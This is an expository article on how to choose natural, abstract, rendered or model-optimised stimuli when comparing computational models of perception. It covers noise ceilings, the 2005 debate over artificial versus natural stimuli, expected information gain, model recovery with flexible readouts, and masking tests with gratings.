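# Choosing between natural, abstract and model-generated stimuli when evaluating models of perception

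## What is compared, and on which stimuli

A computational model of perception is a theory written as a computer program. It takes an image, a sound or some other input and predicts what a person will report or how strongly a neuron will fire. Researchers test the prediction by presenting the same input, called the stimulus, to people or animals and measuring how closely their responses match it. The stimulus might be a striped pattern, a photograph or a film clip.

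Experiments can show only a tiny fraction of all possible images, so researchers have to choose which ones to use, and vision scientists have disagreed for decades about how to choose. Some favour simple patterns whose every property the experimenter controls. Others favour photographs and film, because eyes and brains evolved to deal with scenes like those. Researchers can now also use algorithms to generate images suited to the particular models under test.

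### Two models and twenty people

Suppose an evaluator wants to know which of two models, A and B, better predicts how alike two faces look to people. Both are deep neural networks, programs that pass an image's pixels through a stack of layers and learn their settings from many examples. Because they start from pixels, they are image-computable, meaning they yield a prediction for any image. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, mention a face model that is not. It uses the list of numbers for shape and skin texture from which software generates a face, and it predicts people's similarity judgments about as well as neural networks do. But a photograph of a stranger comes without such a list, so this model can't make a prediction for it.

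The evaluator shows each of 20 people the same six pairs of faces and asks them to rank the pairs from most to least alike. That ranking is the human response. To get a ranking from a model, the evaluator feeds in both faces of each pair, records the activity of the model's units for each face, and computes the distance between the two patterns of activity. The evaluator then ranks the pairs from smallest to largest distance.

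Guo and colleagues, whose experiments follow this procedure, score the agreement between the two orders with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. For six pairs the score is 1 − Σd²/35, where d is the number of places between a pair's positions in the two orders. Suppose model A, compared with one person, swaps the two most similar pairs and also the two least similar ones. Four pairs are out by one place each, so Σd² is 4 and the score is 0.89. If model B puts four pairs out by one place and two pairs out by two, Σd² is 12 and the score is 0.66. The evaluator repeats the calculation for every person and averages the scores.

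Suppose the averages are 0.52 for model A and 0.50 for model B. These scores are better than they look, because even a perfect model could not match the orderings of all 20 people. The people disagree with each other, and any one of them might order the pairs differently on another day. The noise ceiling is the best score a model could reach given that variability.

The evaluator can only estimate upper and lower bounds on the noise ceiling. The upper bound comes from finding the ordering that best fits all 20 people and scoring it on those same people. The lower bound comes from finding the best ordering for 19 people, scoring it on the twentieth, and repeating this with each person left out in turn. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2023) explains that the upper bound is too high because the ordering is partly fitted to the quirks of this group, while the lower bound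 is too low because 19 people give only a rough estimate of what the group has in common. If the bounds here are 0.55 and 0.61, models A and B have both captured most of what the data can show. These data cannot reject a model that reaches the ceiling, but data from more people or other images still might.

Neural responses need the same correction and usually one more step. A network's units do not line up one to one with neurons, or with voxels, the small blocks of brain tissue whose activity a scanner measures. Researchers therefore fit a flexible readout, typically a weighted sum of the model's features, to the responses to some of the stimuli and score its predictions on the rest. The ceiling then depends on how often the experimenter repeats each stimulus. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, give this formula for responses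 averaged over n repetitions, in the simplest case where the brain's underlying response is the same every time:

$$NC = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_\eta^2/n}}$$

Here σ_s² is the variance that the stimulus causes and σ_η² is the variance of the noise in a single presentation. If the noise variance is four times the signal variance, the ceiling is 0.45 for one presentation and 0.87 for the average of twelve. A correlation of 0.4 would be close to the ceiling for one presentation but less than half of it for twelve, so comparing a raw score on gratings with a raw score on film means little.

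Estimates of the ceiling can also be wrong. Maier and colleagues show that the common estimators underestimate it when the repetitions come from different people, whose brains express the same signal in different ways. A readout fitted separately to each person can then score above the estimated ceiling. For such data, they recommend reporting a range from the raw score to the raw score divided by the estimated ceiling, capped at 1.

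### Four kinds of stimulus

An abstract stimulus is a simple constructed pattern that varies in a few known ways, such as a grating (a patch of regular stripes), a field of moving dots or a line figure. Psychologists used such patterns long before there were neural networks to test, and the patterns still reveal faults in current systems. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya (2026) scored 45 vision models against published human data on four tasks about how people group what they see, including finding the odd one out among coloured marks. Several closed commercial models agreed with people markedly less than their accuracy on standard benchmarks would suggest.

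Photographs and films are naturalistic stimuli because their statistics resemble those of everyday scenes. Two of the datasets that Maier and colleagues analyse are typical. In one, three people saw the same 100 photographs 12 times over 12 scanning sessions. In the other, 16 people watched a 48-minute episode of the BBC series *Sherlock* in a scanner. The experimenter picks the photograph or episode but has little control over what varies inside it.

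Rendered stimuli give the experimenter some of that control back, because a computer calculates the picture from a 3D scene whose objects, pose and lighting the experimenter sets. Guo and colleagues rendered faces with the Basel Face Model, software that builds heads from adjustable shape and texture. In one experiment, they turned the left-hand face of every pair in a trial to one angle and the right-hand face to another. Turning a head changes many pixels but not the person's identity. Such changes, which alter the image but not what the observer must report, are called nuisance variation.

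An algorithm creates model-optimised stimuli by adjusting an image or set of images until one or more models respond in a chosen way. Guo and colleagues also used such stimuli to compare six networks. They optimised sets of face pairs until the networks predicted clearly different dissimilarities, which makes the pairs controversial stimuli. Other algorithms produce model metamers, which are physically different images that produce the same responses in a model.

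The labels describe how a stimulus was made, and they can overlap. Some of the controversial pairs were rendered heads, and others were photorealistic faces generated by the network StyleGAN3.

### Which model is better, and does it hold up?

An evaluator may want to know which of several rival models is best, or whether a model still predicts responses under natural conditions. Even a good set of images often won't answer both questions.

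If models A and B predict nearly the same order for six randomly drawn pairs, averages of 0.52 and 0.50 give a fair idea of how either would do on other random pairs, but almost no idea of which is right. Guo and colleagues had this problem with random frontal faces. Their six networks had the same architecture but different training, some on real photographs and some on synthetic faces, and no two differed significantly in how well they predicted people's judgments. If the evaluator instead uses pairs that A and B put in opposite orders, twenty people may be enough to decide between the models. But the new scores no longer estimate everyday performance, because the evaluator chose the pairs for the models' disagreement.

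For some questions about the retina, white noise is more informative than a natural movie. The model in *Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity in responses of primate retinal ganglion cells* (2026) can blur the image slightly before it computes local contrast, and the best amount of blur indicates the spatial scale at which a cell combines light nonlinearly. With a natural movie as the stimulus, fine blurring hardly changed the model's accuracy, because natural scenes have most of their power in coarse structure and fine blurring removes very little of it. The amount of blur did matter with white noise, in which every pixel flickers at random, because white noise has plenty of fine structure. The movie was still useful for testing whether local contrast improves predictions, and for several cell types the model that included it predicted responses to the movie better than a simpler model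 that did not.

Simple stimuli have the opposite weakness. *Linking normative models of natural tasks to descriptive models of neural response* (2017) points out that film clips sharing a single speed differ far more from one another in texture and shape than drifting gratings or random dots do. A model might get the speed of every grating right but fail on film, because gratings don't test whether it can ignore texture. At a Vision Sciences Society symposium, *Artifice versus realism as an experimental methodology* (2016), vision scientist Johannes Burge described the field as full of models that account beautifully for performance with artificial stimuli but generalise poorly to natural ones. This is one speaker's summary in a talk abstract, without figures, but the mechanism behind it seems plausible.

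### The exchange of 2005

In December 2005, *Nature Neuroscience* published two essays with opposing views on which stimuli to use when studying visual neurons. Rust and Movshon (2005), in *In praise of artifice*, defended bars, gratings and other synthetic patterns. Felsen and Dan (2005), in *A natural approach to studying vision*, argued that natural stimuli were vital. Much of the dispute concerned primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes.

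Rust and Movshon's strongest argument is that photographs make it hard to tell what causes a neuron to respond, because their features are correlated. An edge, for example, tends to continue and to separate regions that also differ in brightness and texture. If a neuron fires whenever a certain feature appears, it may be responding to that feature or to another that tends to occur with it. An analyst can correct for such correlations if the neuron's workings are simple, but if they are unknown, the correction requires assumptions about the computation the experiment was meant to discover. With a grating, the experimenter can change one property and hold the rest constant.

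The textbook model of a V1 neuron around 1985 had one or two filters followed by a threshold. By 2005 researchers had added more filters, several controls that adjust sensitivity, adaptation to recent contrast, suppression from the surrounding region and more realistic spiking. Rust and Movshon also observe that every one of these additions came from experiments with synthetic stimuli. But Felsen and Dan note that most ideas about sensory processing had come from experiments with simple stimuli. Since a method that nearly everyone uses will produce nearly all the discoveries, this history is weaker evidence for synthetic stimuli than it seems.

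Rust and Movshon thought responses to natural scenes would always be the standard for testing a model, and they allowed that exploring higher visual areas, where nobody knew the circuitry, might have to begin with natural images. But they objected to building models from natural images. They argued that when a model fails on natural scenes, the failure does not reveal which part is missing, and the experimenter has to go back to designed patterns to find out.

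Felsen and Dan argue that to understand how neural circuits process what an animal meets in its environment, researchers need to know how neurons respond to such input, and that responses to simple patterns may not be enough to work this out. The best support came from an experiment they had published with two colleagues that September, *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes* (Felsen, Touryan et al., 2005). The team recorded from neurons in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats and worked out which small pattern of light and dark each neuron preferred. They then presented that pattern at the same strength within patches of natural images and within random patterns of equal overall contrast.

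All 14 complex cells in the main comparison were more sensitive in natural images. Complex cells are V1 neurons that respond to a pattern even when its light and dark parts are swapped, and the standard model of them predicts that the setting makes no difference. The higher sensitivity came from the way natural images align their components into edges and contours, rather than from their mix of coarse and fine detail. Simple cells, whose responses depend on which parts are light and which are dark, showed no difference.

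This is a real finding about V1 that gratings alone had not produced, but it is less clear that it refutes Rust and Movshon. They claimed that no V1 response to natural stimuli had been shown to fall outside the extended model, but they also admitted that nobody could yet fit the whole model to a single cell, which made the claim close to untestable. Felsen and colleagues compared their result with published models of complex cells and attributed it to the influence of context, which the extended model includes in some form. Their experiment also needed artificial patterns, matched to the natural ones frame by frame, for comparison.

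Dan and Rust, though from different camps, were both co-authors of Carandini, Demb and colleagues (2005), *Do we know what the early visual system does?*. Medical Xpress (2008) reported a result of the kind that Rust and Movshon had asked for. Valerio Mante and colleagues had built a model of early visual responses from gratings of varying brightness and contrast, and it also predicted responses to an entirely different class of stimuli. The argument has continued. At the Vision Sciences Society symposium, Movshon listed what synthetic stimuli had achieved and asked, "What more could a reasonable person want?" David Brainard, who studies colour, presented physically accurate computer graphics there as an intermediate choice. Victor (2026), in *Narrowing the gap between analytically convenient and naturalistic stimuli*, thinks the gap looks wide mainly because the mathematics of natural images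 is unfinished.

### Peters and Kriegeskorte on naturalism

Older V1 models have a handful of parts, and an experimenter can design a grating to test each one. By 2021 researchers were using deep networks, which have millions of parameters that nobody chose individually. Peters and Kriegeskorte (2021) discussed the choice of stimuli for such networks in *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks*. They define naturalism as the degree to which the world of a task resembles the real one, and they treat it as a scale. Cognitive scientists had mostly worked at the abstract end and engineers at the natural end, and simulated 3D environments offered a way to cover the range between them.

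They cite Rust and Movshon in arguing that abstract stimuli are useful for judging among simple models, but they see explaining perception under natural conditions as the ultimate goal. They argue that stimuli optimised to separate complex models can combine the two approaches, because the resulting images are synthetic and selective but also reflect the natural image statistics that the models have learned.

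Peters and Kriegeskorte support this with an argument that bears on the 2005 dispute. Psychologists simplify a task so that they can interpret the behaviour on its own. For example, if people respond faster when two dots lie on the same line, researchers can infer something about how vision follows lines. Behaviour in a rich scene is much harder to interpret that way. But when the theories are working programs, researchers can run each one on the rich scene and see which best predicts the behaviour. Peters and Kriegeskorte conclude that researchers with explicit models can use more natural tasks. They suggest making tasks more natural gradually, for instance by replacing the plain shapes in an object-tracking task with photographs or 3D models of objects.

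This meets only half of Rust and Movshon's objection. A comparison on natural scenes can show that model A beats model B, but if both fall short of the noise ceiling, it does not show what they lack. The proposal to optimise stimuli also depends on the models being compared. An optimised image can reflect natural statistics only as far as those models have learned them, and the evaluator is partly trying to find out how well they have.

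## Predicting whether a stimulus set can tell the models apart

An evaluator can estimate how well an image will separate two models before showing it to anyone, because both models already predict how people will respond to it. Suppose the task is simpler than ranking faces, and people see an image with two dots on it and answer yes or no when asked whether both dots lie on the same object. For one photograph, model A predicts "yes" with probability 0.90 and model B with probability 0.85. For a line figure that the evaluator constructed, A again predicts 0.90 but B predicts 0.30.

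The evaluator starts by treating the two models as equally likely, then uses Bayes' rule to update on a single answer. A "yes" to the photograph raises the probability of model A from 50% to 51%. A "no" lowers it to 40%, but that answer is unlikely under both models. With the line figure, a "yes" raises the probability of A to 75% and a "no" lowers it to 12.5%.

### Expected information per trial

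Expected information gain puts this into one number. It is the average amount by which an answer will reduce the uncertainty about which model is correct. Statisticians measure uncertainty as entropy, in bits. If the probability of "yes" is p, the entropy of the answer is

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0 when the answer is certain. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, show how to get the expected gain from the predictions alone, without working through Bayes' rule for every possible answer. They wanted to choose informative training data for a classifier, but the same shortcut works when the unknown is which of two models is correct. If the models are equally likely and predict "yes" with probabilities p_A and p_B, the gain is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus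 the average entropy of the two predictions:

$$\text{gain} = h\left(\frac{p_A+p_B}{2}\right) - \frac{h(p_A)+h(p_B)}{2}$$

| | Photograph | Line figure |
|---|---|---|
| Model A's probability of "yes" | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Model B's probability of "yes" | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Averaged prediction | 0.875 | 0.60 |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction (bits) | 0.5436 | 0.9710 |
| Average entropy of the two predictions (bits) | 0.5394 | 0.6751 |
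| Expected information gain (bits) | 0.004 | 0.296 |

An answer to the line figure gives about 70 times as much evidence about which model is correct as an answer to the photograph. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 for the correct model would take roughly 400 independent answers to photographs like this one, or about five to figures like the line figure.

An image on which both models predict 0.50 cannot help choose between them, even though the response has the highest possible entropy. Both parts of the formula equal 1 bit, so the gain is zero. Houlsby and colleagues point out that methods based only on overall uncertainty can keep selecting such cases. A useful stimulus is one for which the models make confident but different predictions.

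*Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience* (DiMattina and Zhang, 2013) gives a similar rule for neurons, where the response is a firing rate instead of a yes or no. If the noise is Gaussian and two fitted models predict rates f₁(x) and f₂(x) for stimulus x, the best stimulus for choosing between them maximises [f₁(x) − f₂(x)]².

*Optimal Bayesian design for model discrimination via classification* (2018) traces expected information gain to a 1967 paper by Box and Hill and calls it the most popular criterion for designing experiments that discriminate between models. *Designing Optimal Behavioral Experiments Using Machine Learning* (2023) applies the criterion to experiments on human behaviour.

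Experimenters who skip the calculation often look for a stimulus to which the models give opposite answers, which can mislead them. *Practical optimal experiment design with probabilistic programs* (2016) computed the expected gain for 933 possible experiments on how people sort objects into categories. The best had an expected gain of 0.08 nats from a single participant (a nat is 1.44 bits). A classic design by Medin and Schaffer had an expected gain of 0.03 nats and ranked near the bottom third. Medin and Schaffer had chosen it to include an object that one model would put in category A and the other in category B, but the predicted difference was small and the remaining objects contributed little.

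Experts' intuitions can fail too. *Computational optimization of associative learning experiments* describes a 2018 study in which Balietti and colleagues asked experts in economics and behavioural science to choose two settings of an economic game so that rival models would disagree as much as possible. The experts' design was more expensive and less informative than a computed one. But computing a design makes little difference if the data are very noisy under any design, or if a design chosen by hand already separates the models almost perfectly.

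### What the calculation leaves out

A stimulus can have a high expected gain even if both models are wrong. Suppose 100 people see the line figure and 60 of them answer "yes". Model A predicted 90 and model B predicted 30, so each is wrong by 30 people. Bayes' rule still gives odds of about 150,000 to 1 in favour of B, because A gave "no" a probability of only 10%, and the 40 "no" answers count heavily against it. An evaluator who looked only at the odds would not notice that both models had failed.

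The gain also depends on assumptions about noise. Many networks produce distances between images rather than probabilities, so the evaluator has to add a rule that turns a distance into a probability of answering "yes". If people guess at random on one trial in five, the predictions for the line figure become 0.82 and 0.34, and the gain falls from 0.30 to 0.18 bits. The gain also depends on the probabilities assigned to the models at the start. *Knowing what to know* describes an adaptive procedure in which the experimenter sets probabilities for the models and their parameters, presents the most informative stimulus and updates the probabilities after each response. The starting probabilities therefore affect which stimuli people see.

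The number also doesn't indicate whether a result will generalise. If all the informative stimuli are line figures with gaps in their outlines, the experiment will show which model handles gaps more like people do, but the other model might still be better on photographs. An evaluator who wants to know about photographs has to include some, even if they provide only 0.004 bits each.

### Model recovery

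Expected gain describes one stimulus and one response. A real experiment combines many responses, often fits a readout to each model and then compares scores, and any of these steps can go wrong. Model recovery tests the whole procedure on simulated data for which the correct answer is known. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, recommend doing this before collecting real data. It works like this:

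1. Choose one candidate model and use it to generate responses to every stimulus in the planned experiment, with as much random variation as people show.
2. Fit all the candidates to these simulated responses, including the one that produced them, using the same code that will analyse the real data.
3. Record which candidate fits best, after allowing for differences in flexibility or scoring on responses kept out of the fit.
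4. Repeat this many times with fresh random variation, and with each of the other candidates as the source.

The evaluator puts the results in a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each model that generated data and a column for each model that won. Recovery accuracy is the share of simulations in which the model that generated the data also won. Guessing would give 50% with two candidates and 5% with twenty.

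In *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022) used model recovery to compare three sets of 72 face pairs. They drew the first set at random, spaced the pairs in the second systematically from identical faces to faces at opposite extremes, and optimised the third, controversial set so that six networks would disagree about it. To simulate an observer, they added noise to the predictions of a copy of one network, trained from different random starting weights. The controversial set gave the most accurate recovery, and its advantage was greatest when the noise was high.

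Golan and colleagues then showed each set to 30 people. People agreed closely about the systematic pairs, so the noise ceiling was high. But all six networks came close to that ceiling, with small and mostly insignificant differences between them, so these reliable responses did little to tell the networks apart. On the controversial pairs, one network predicted people's judgments significantly better than the other five did.

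### Twenty networks and the odd one out

The face networks had no readout fitted to people's judgments. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested the effect of fitting one, using a far larger dataset. The data came from THINGS, a public collection of 4.7 million responses about 1,854 photographs of objects. People saw three photographs at a time and picked the odd one out.

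The candidates were 20 vision networks with varied designs. Some had learned to label photographs, some to match pictures with text, and others had trained on images without labels. For each set of three photographs a, b and c, Avitan and Golan computed the similarity S of every pair from the activity in a late layer of the network. The odd one out is the photograph that doesn't belong to the most similar pair, so the probability of choosing a depends on how alike b and c are:

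$$P(a) = \frac{e^{S_{bc}/T}}{e^{S_{ab}/T}+e^{S_{ac}/T}+e^{S_{bc}/T}}$$

The temperature T sets how random the choices are. Before computing the similarities, Avitan and Golan multiplied the network's features by a matrix of weights that could stretch, shrink and mix them. They fitted the matrix to 4.5 million human responses. For a network with 1,024 units in the chosen layer, the matrix has just over a million weights.

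People often disagree about the odd one out. In a separate part of the dataset, about 30 people judged the same 1,000 triplets, and a person's choice matched the majority of the others 67.8% of the time. Avitan and Golan adjusted each network's temperature until its simulated responses varied as much as people's did. They note that earlier recovery tests of neural networks had mostly used noiseless network activity as the data, which makes recovery easier than in any real experiment.

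In each simulation, Avitan and Golan used one fitted network to generate responses to new random triplets. They then returned to the unfitted features of all 20 networks, including the one that had generated the responses, and fitted a new readout for each to the simulated responses. They scored each network's predictions on photographs not used in its fitting. They ran 600 simulations at each of 18 dataset sizes, from 50 to 4.2 million training triplets.

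With a few thousand triplets, the network that had produced the data ranked first less than 20% of the time. With 100,000, which Avitan and Golan regard as typical of smaller experiments, the rate was still below 50%. It levelled off below 80%, even with 4.2 million. One network, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, repeatedly ranked first on data that other networks had produced. Four of the 20 networks had an average rank worse than second on their own data.

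Adding ten more networks, most of them trained on pictures with text, lowered recovery to about 70%. Avitan and Golan also checked whether the winner in this larger group at least had the same type of training as the network that generated the data. It did in just over 70% of simulations, though there were only three types. The winner had the same broad type of architecture, out of two, in about 70%.

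These percentages are specific to this task and these candidate models. Avitan and Golan simulated only behaviour, in which each trial yields one of three choices. A brain recording yields many continuous values at once, so recovery from neural data could be better or worse. Recovery was also easier in the simulations because the true model was always among the candidates. In a real experiment, no candidate is likely to match exactly what the brain does. Good recovery is therefore necessary for trusting a comparison, but not sufficient.

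### How a flexible readout hides differences

Suppose people judge objects mainly by their use. One network's features mostly reflect use, while another's mostly reflect colour, with a little information about use. Without fitting, the colour network predicts people's judgments poorly. A fitted readout can give less weight to its colour features and more to its use features, so that both networks are accurate and make nearly the same predictions. The evaluator then loses most of the evidence that distinguished them.

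Avitan and Golan's scores on the real human responses fit this picture. All are percentages of choices predicted correctly, where guessing would give 33%:

| What the readout can adjust | Weights for 1,024 units | Average of 20 networks | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 43 | 37 to 54 |
| The strength of each feature | 1,024 | 49 | 40 to 56 |
| Strength and mixing of all features | 1,048,576 | 55 | 51 to 60 |

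The most flexible readout, a full matrix, raised the average by 12 points and cut the gap between the best and worst networks from 17 points to 9. It also changed the order of the top networks. A network called ViT-L/16 beat CLIP by almost six points without fitting, but with the full matrix CLIP was ahead by 0.3 points, and no single network was significantly better than all the others.

Fitting also greatly changed each network's representational geometry, which is the set of distances between its responses to different stimuli. Before fitting, the geometries of different networks typically correlated at 0.2 to 0.5, and afterwards they were much more alike. Networks were harder to recover from their own data if their geometry had to shift further to match people, or if their fitted features varied along more independent dimensions. Differences in the number of weights don't seem to explain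 the errors, because recovery did not improve when Avitan and Golan reduced every network to 500 features.

Fitting a readout can still be justified. People differ from each other, and scoring without any fitting would penalise a network that had the right features in the wrong proportions. Some users, such as engineers building brain-computer interfaces, may need only accurate predictions. But a researcher who wants to know which network works more like human vision can't assume it is the one that predicts most accurately after fitting. In the recovery simulations, Avitan and Golan found that each increase in flexibility improved accuracy but made the networks harder to tell apart.

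### Changing the stimuli instead

Avitan and Golan suggest three ways to avoid this trade-off. Researchers could restrict the readout, for instance by preventing features from cancelling each other or by limiting it to the kinds of variation found between people. They could build models that need less fitting. Or they could change the stimuli, choosing images unlike those used for fitting, or images on which the fitted models still disagree.

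The simulations used random triplets, and networks fitted to the same responses will agree about many of them. Each triplet they agree about carries as little information as the photograph with predictions of 0.90 and 0.85, which is why the networks were hard to tell apart even with millions of random triplets. This is a reason to change the stimuli, but Avitan and Golan did not test selected triplets, so evidence that selecting them helps has to come from other studies.

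DiMattina and Zhang simulated a neuron that added the outputs of its internal units, then compared two models that differed only in whether they added or multiplied those outputs. After a first round of stimuli, chosen to estimate each model's parameters, a standard model-selection rule picked the correct model about half the time. After 500 more stimuli, optimised to make the two models disagree, it was correct in 24 of 25 runs. Extra random stimuli did not help. The simulation has only two small models, and one of them is exactly right, so it can't show how large the benefit would be for 20 deep networks.

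Extra stimuli chosen for parameter estimation helped only moderately in the same simulation. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) helps to explain this with a formula that splits the expected information from an experiment into information about which family of models is correct and information about the parameters within each family. When an evaluator fits a readout, an image can be very informative about the readout's weights without helping to separate the models. Both kinds of information are useful when the weights are unknown, but a search that adds them together may use much of the experiment to estimate the weights.

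### Before running the experiment

The easiest check is to run every candidate model on every planned stimulus and compute the expected gain. If nearly all the values are close to zero, the evaluator needs other stimuli. It also helps to include several copies of each network trained from different random starting weights, as Golan and colleagues did. If two copies of model A differ on an image as much as A and B do, responses to that image reflect the starting weights as much as the theory being tested.

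The evaluator should then run a small pilot in which several people judge the same stimuli, and set the noise in the recovery simulation so that simulated observers disagree as often as the pilot participants did. Wilson and Collins show that models that are easy to identify when noise is low can become almost indistinguishable when it is higher. The simulation should also use the planned number of people and trials, and the same readout as the final analysis.

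An average recovery score can hide a problem with a particular model. Wilson and Collins simulated five models of how people choose between two slot machines. A model that chooses at random always won on data it had generated, while the most complex model won on its own data only 30% of the time. But when the random model won, there was only a 54% chance that it had generated the data, because it also won on noisy data from other models. When the complex model won, the chance was 97%. An evaluator who expects model B to win should therefore work out how often B would win if another candidate were correct.

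Repeating the simulation with more trials shows whether a larger experiment is worth the money. If recovery is still rising at the planned size, more participants will help. If it has levelled off well below 100%, as it did in Avitan and Golan's simulations, different stimuli or a stricter readout would be a better use of the money.

Another useful test is to remove the true model from the candidates and see whether the analysis picks the most similar one left. Avitan and Golan cite a 2023 study by Han, Poggio and Cheung that did this with noiseless network activity. A method without a fitted readout had trouble identifying even the broad family of the removed network, and linear regression did somewhat better. So when no candidate is exactly right, a stricter comparison that leaves out the fitted readout isn't always safer.

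Finally, the evaluator should decide in advance what the winning model must get right, beyond predicting the data better than the other models. Wilson and Collins recommend simulating the winning model and checking that it reproduces the main patterns in the real data. For the line figure, the evaluator could require the model's predicted share of "yes" answers to fall within the margin of error of the observed share. If 60 of 100 people answered "yes", that range would be about 50% to 70%, so model A, which predicts 90%, and model B, which predicts 30%, would both fail.

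## Testing with simple abstract stimuli

If the available photographs can't distinguish between two models, the evaluator can often build simple patterns that will. The evaluator chooses a factor that the models treat differently, makes patterns in which only that factor changes, works out what each model predicts for them, and then gives people and models the same test.

### Masking between gratings

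A faint patch of stripes is harder to see on top of another striped pattern than on plain grey, and hardest to see when the two patterns are alike. Vision scientists call this masking. Many models of V1 explain it by divisive normalisation, in which the activity of neighbouring units reduces each unit's response. For a unit that responds to the faint patch, a simplified version is

$$R = \frac{e}{b + e + wm}$$

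Here e is the energy of the patch, m is the energy of the background, and w is how strongly the background inhibits the unit. The constant b sets how soon the response levels off as the patch gains contrast.

Suppose models A and B differ only in w. In model A, w is 1 for every background. In model B, it is 1 if the background's stripes are as fine as those of the patch, but 0.1 if they are much finer or coarser. The factor to vary is therefore the background's spatial frequency, which is the number of stripes in a given width. The evaluator keeps the contrast, size, position and duration constant, and turns the background's stripes at right angles to those of the patch so that they don't excite the unit directly. If e and b are 1 and m is 3, the models predict these responses:

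| Background | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Same frequency as the patch | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Very different frequency | 0.20 | 0.43 |

Only the last row distinguishes between the models, but the other two are needed to check that the stripes mask the patch. If people saw the patch equally well on plain grey and on stripes of the same frequency, there would be no masking, and their answers in the last row would be little help in choosing between the models.

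Changing the background's frequency also changes how visible it is, because people see coarse stripes more easily than very fine ones of equal contrast. A fine background might therefore mask less because it looks fainter. Experimenters usually control for this by testing both a coarse patch and a fine patch on each background, coarse and fine. If similarity matters, each patch will be harder to see on the background that matches its frequency. Faintness alone could not produce this pattern, because a fainter background would mask both patches less.

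People might see two brief displays per trial and report which one contained the patch. The evaluator then finds the contrast at which they are right 75% of the time. A model can take the same test if it has a rule for turning its responses into visibility. Martinez-Garcia, Bertalmío and Malo (2019), in *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded*, use the distance between the model's responses to the background with and without the patch:

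$$d = \left(\sum_j |\Delta x_j|^q\right)^{1/q}$$

where Δx_j is the change in unit j, and q is usually 2, although researchers disagree about the best value. The model's threshold is the contrast at which d reaches some fixed level. The evaluator can set that level using the plain grey background, but has to leave it alone afterwards, or the comparison becomes partly a fit.

### A fault that photographs did not reveal

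Martinez-Garcia and colleagues used such patterns to check a model of early vision that they had fitted to photographs. The photographs came from TID2008, a database of natural images degraded by noise, compression and other distortions, along with people's ratings of them. After being fitted to 4% of the database, the model matched the ratings more closely than SSIM, the standard measure of image quality in engineering.

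They then gave the model coarse and fine striped patches of increasing contrast, on backgrounds with four contrasts and three orientations. The model's response correctly grew with the contrast of the patch and then levelled off, was larger for coarse patches, and fell as the background gained contrast. But coarse backgrounds reduced its response to the fine patch as much as fine backgrounds did. Anyone looking at the patterns can see that this is wrong, because the fine patch stands out more on the coarse background.

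In the V1 stage of this model, units inhibited each other only if they preferred the same frequency and orientation. The team added inhibition between units with different preferences and kept the old settings wherever possible, but the new version produced the same error. The curves came out in the right order only after the team adjusted the strength of the inhibition by hand, mainly for units that prefer fine stripes. The repaired model predicted the ratings of photographs about as well as the unrepaired one, with no significant difference.

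So the photographs could not have shown which version was right. Martinez-Garcia and colleagues explain that the database has no systematic examples of masking between different frequencies, so a model can get such masking wrong without losing accuracy. But their test was only qualitative. They compared the model's curves with what a viewer sees and with published recordings from V1 neurons, and did not measure thresholds. They also tuned the repaired model on the patterns they used to judge it, so its success shows that a repair is possible but doesn't show that the model would predict new masking data.

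### When a few patterns are enough

Victor explains that vision scientists first adopted spots and gratings because they could calculate a linear system's response to any image from its responses to a complete set of simple patterns. This works because a linear system's response to two patterns shown together is the sum of its responses to each one alone.

In an image with only two pixels, a neuron might respond with 3 to a spot of brightness 1 on the left and with −1 (a drop below its resting rate) to the same spot on the right. If the neuron is linear, an image with brightness 2 on the left and 1 on the right will produce 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. The experimenter could instead use two tiny "gratings", a uniform pattern (1, 1), which produces 2, and an alternating pattern (1, −1), which produces 4. The image (2, 1) is 1.5 times the uniform pattern plus 0.5 times the alternating one, so the predicted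 response is 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4, which is again 5. Real images need far more patterns, but a linear neuron needs only one measurement for each. If the neuron adds its inputs and then passes the total through a fixed curve, such as a threshold, a few measurements for each are enough.

Either set works in theory, but gratings have practical advantages. A spot that matches the eye's finest resolution has to be small and brief, so it must be very bright to get a measurable response, and responses to strong stimuli tend to be nonlinear. Gratings change smoothly and can drive the neuron at lower contrast. The response also usually varies smoothly with the grating's frequency, so the experimenter can skip most frequencies. Gratings also provide a test of linearity, because a strictly linear system can't respond to a flickering grating at higher multiples of the flicker rate.

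The argument fails for a neuron that fires only when both pixels are bright. Each spot alone produces no response, so the sum predicts no response to the pair, but the two spots together might produce a response of 10. The argument also fails for narrowly tuned neurons. A neuron that responds only to faces could stay silent for every spot and grating in the set. Victor thinks these problems make the approach much less useful for neurons more than one synapse from the sense organ.

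Random noise includes combinations of pixels as well as single pixels, and it has worked for neurons in the retina and V1 with fairly simple nonlinearities. But there are so many possible images that any particular one almost never appears in the noise, so noise misses much of what neurons respond to in V4, an area further along the visual pathway. Victor describes natural images as a shortcut to the small region of possible images that these neurons respond to.

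Deep networks are also strongly nonlinear, so an evaluator can't expect their responses to gratings to determine their responses to photographs. With these models, gratings are useful for testing a particular hypothesis, such as whether similarity affects masking.

Victor suggests, more speculatively by his own description, that the gap between natural and mathematically convenient stimuli could narrow, because the physical processes that produce natural images constrain their statistics. For example, the power in natural images falls with roughly the square of spatial frequency. When a person walks forward, near objects pass out of view and distant ones grow larger, but the view is still a natural scene. Its statistics therefore can't depend on scale, and only this spectrum stays the same when the scale changes. A similar argument for partly transparent objects, as in mammograms, gives a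 cube instead of a square.

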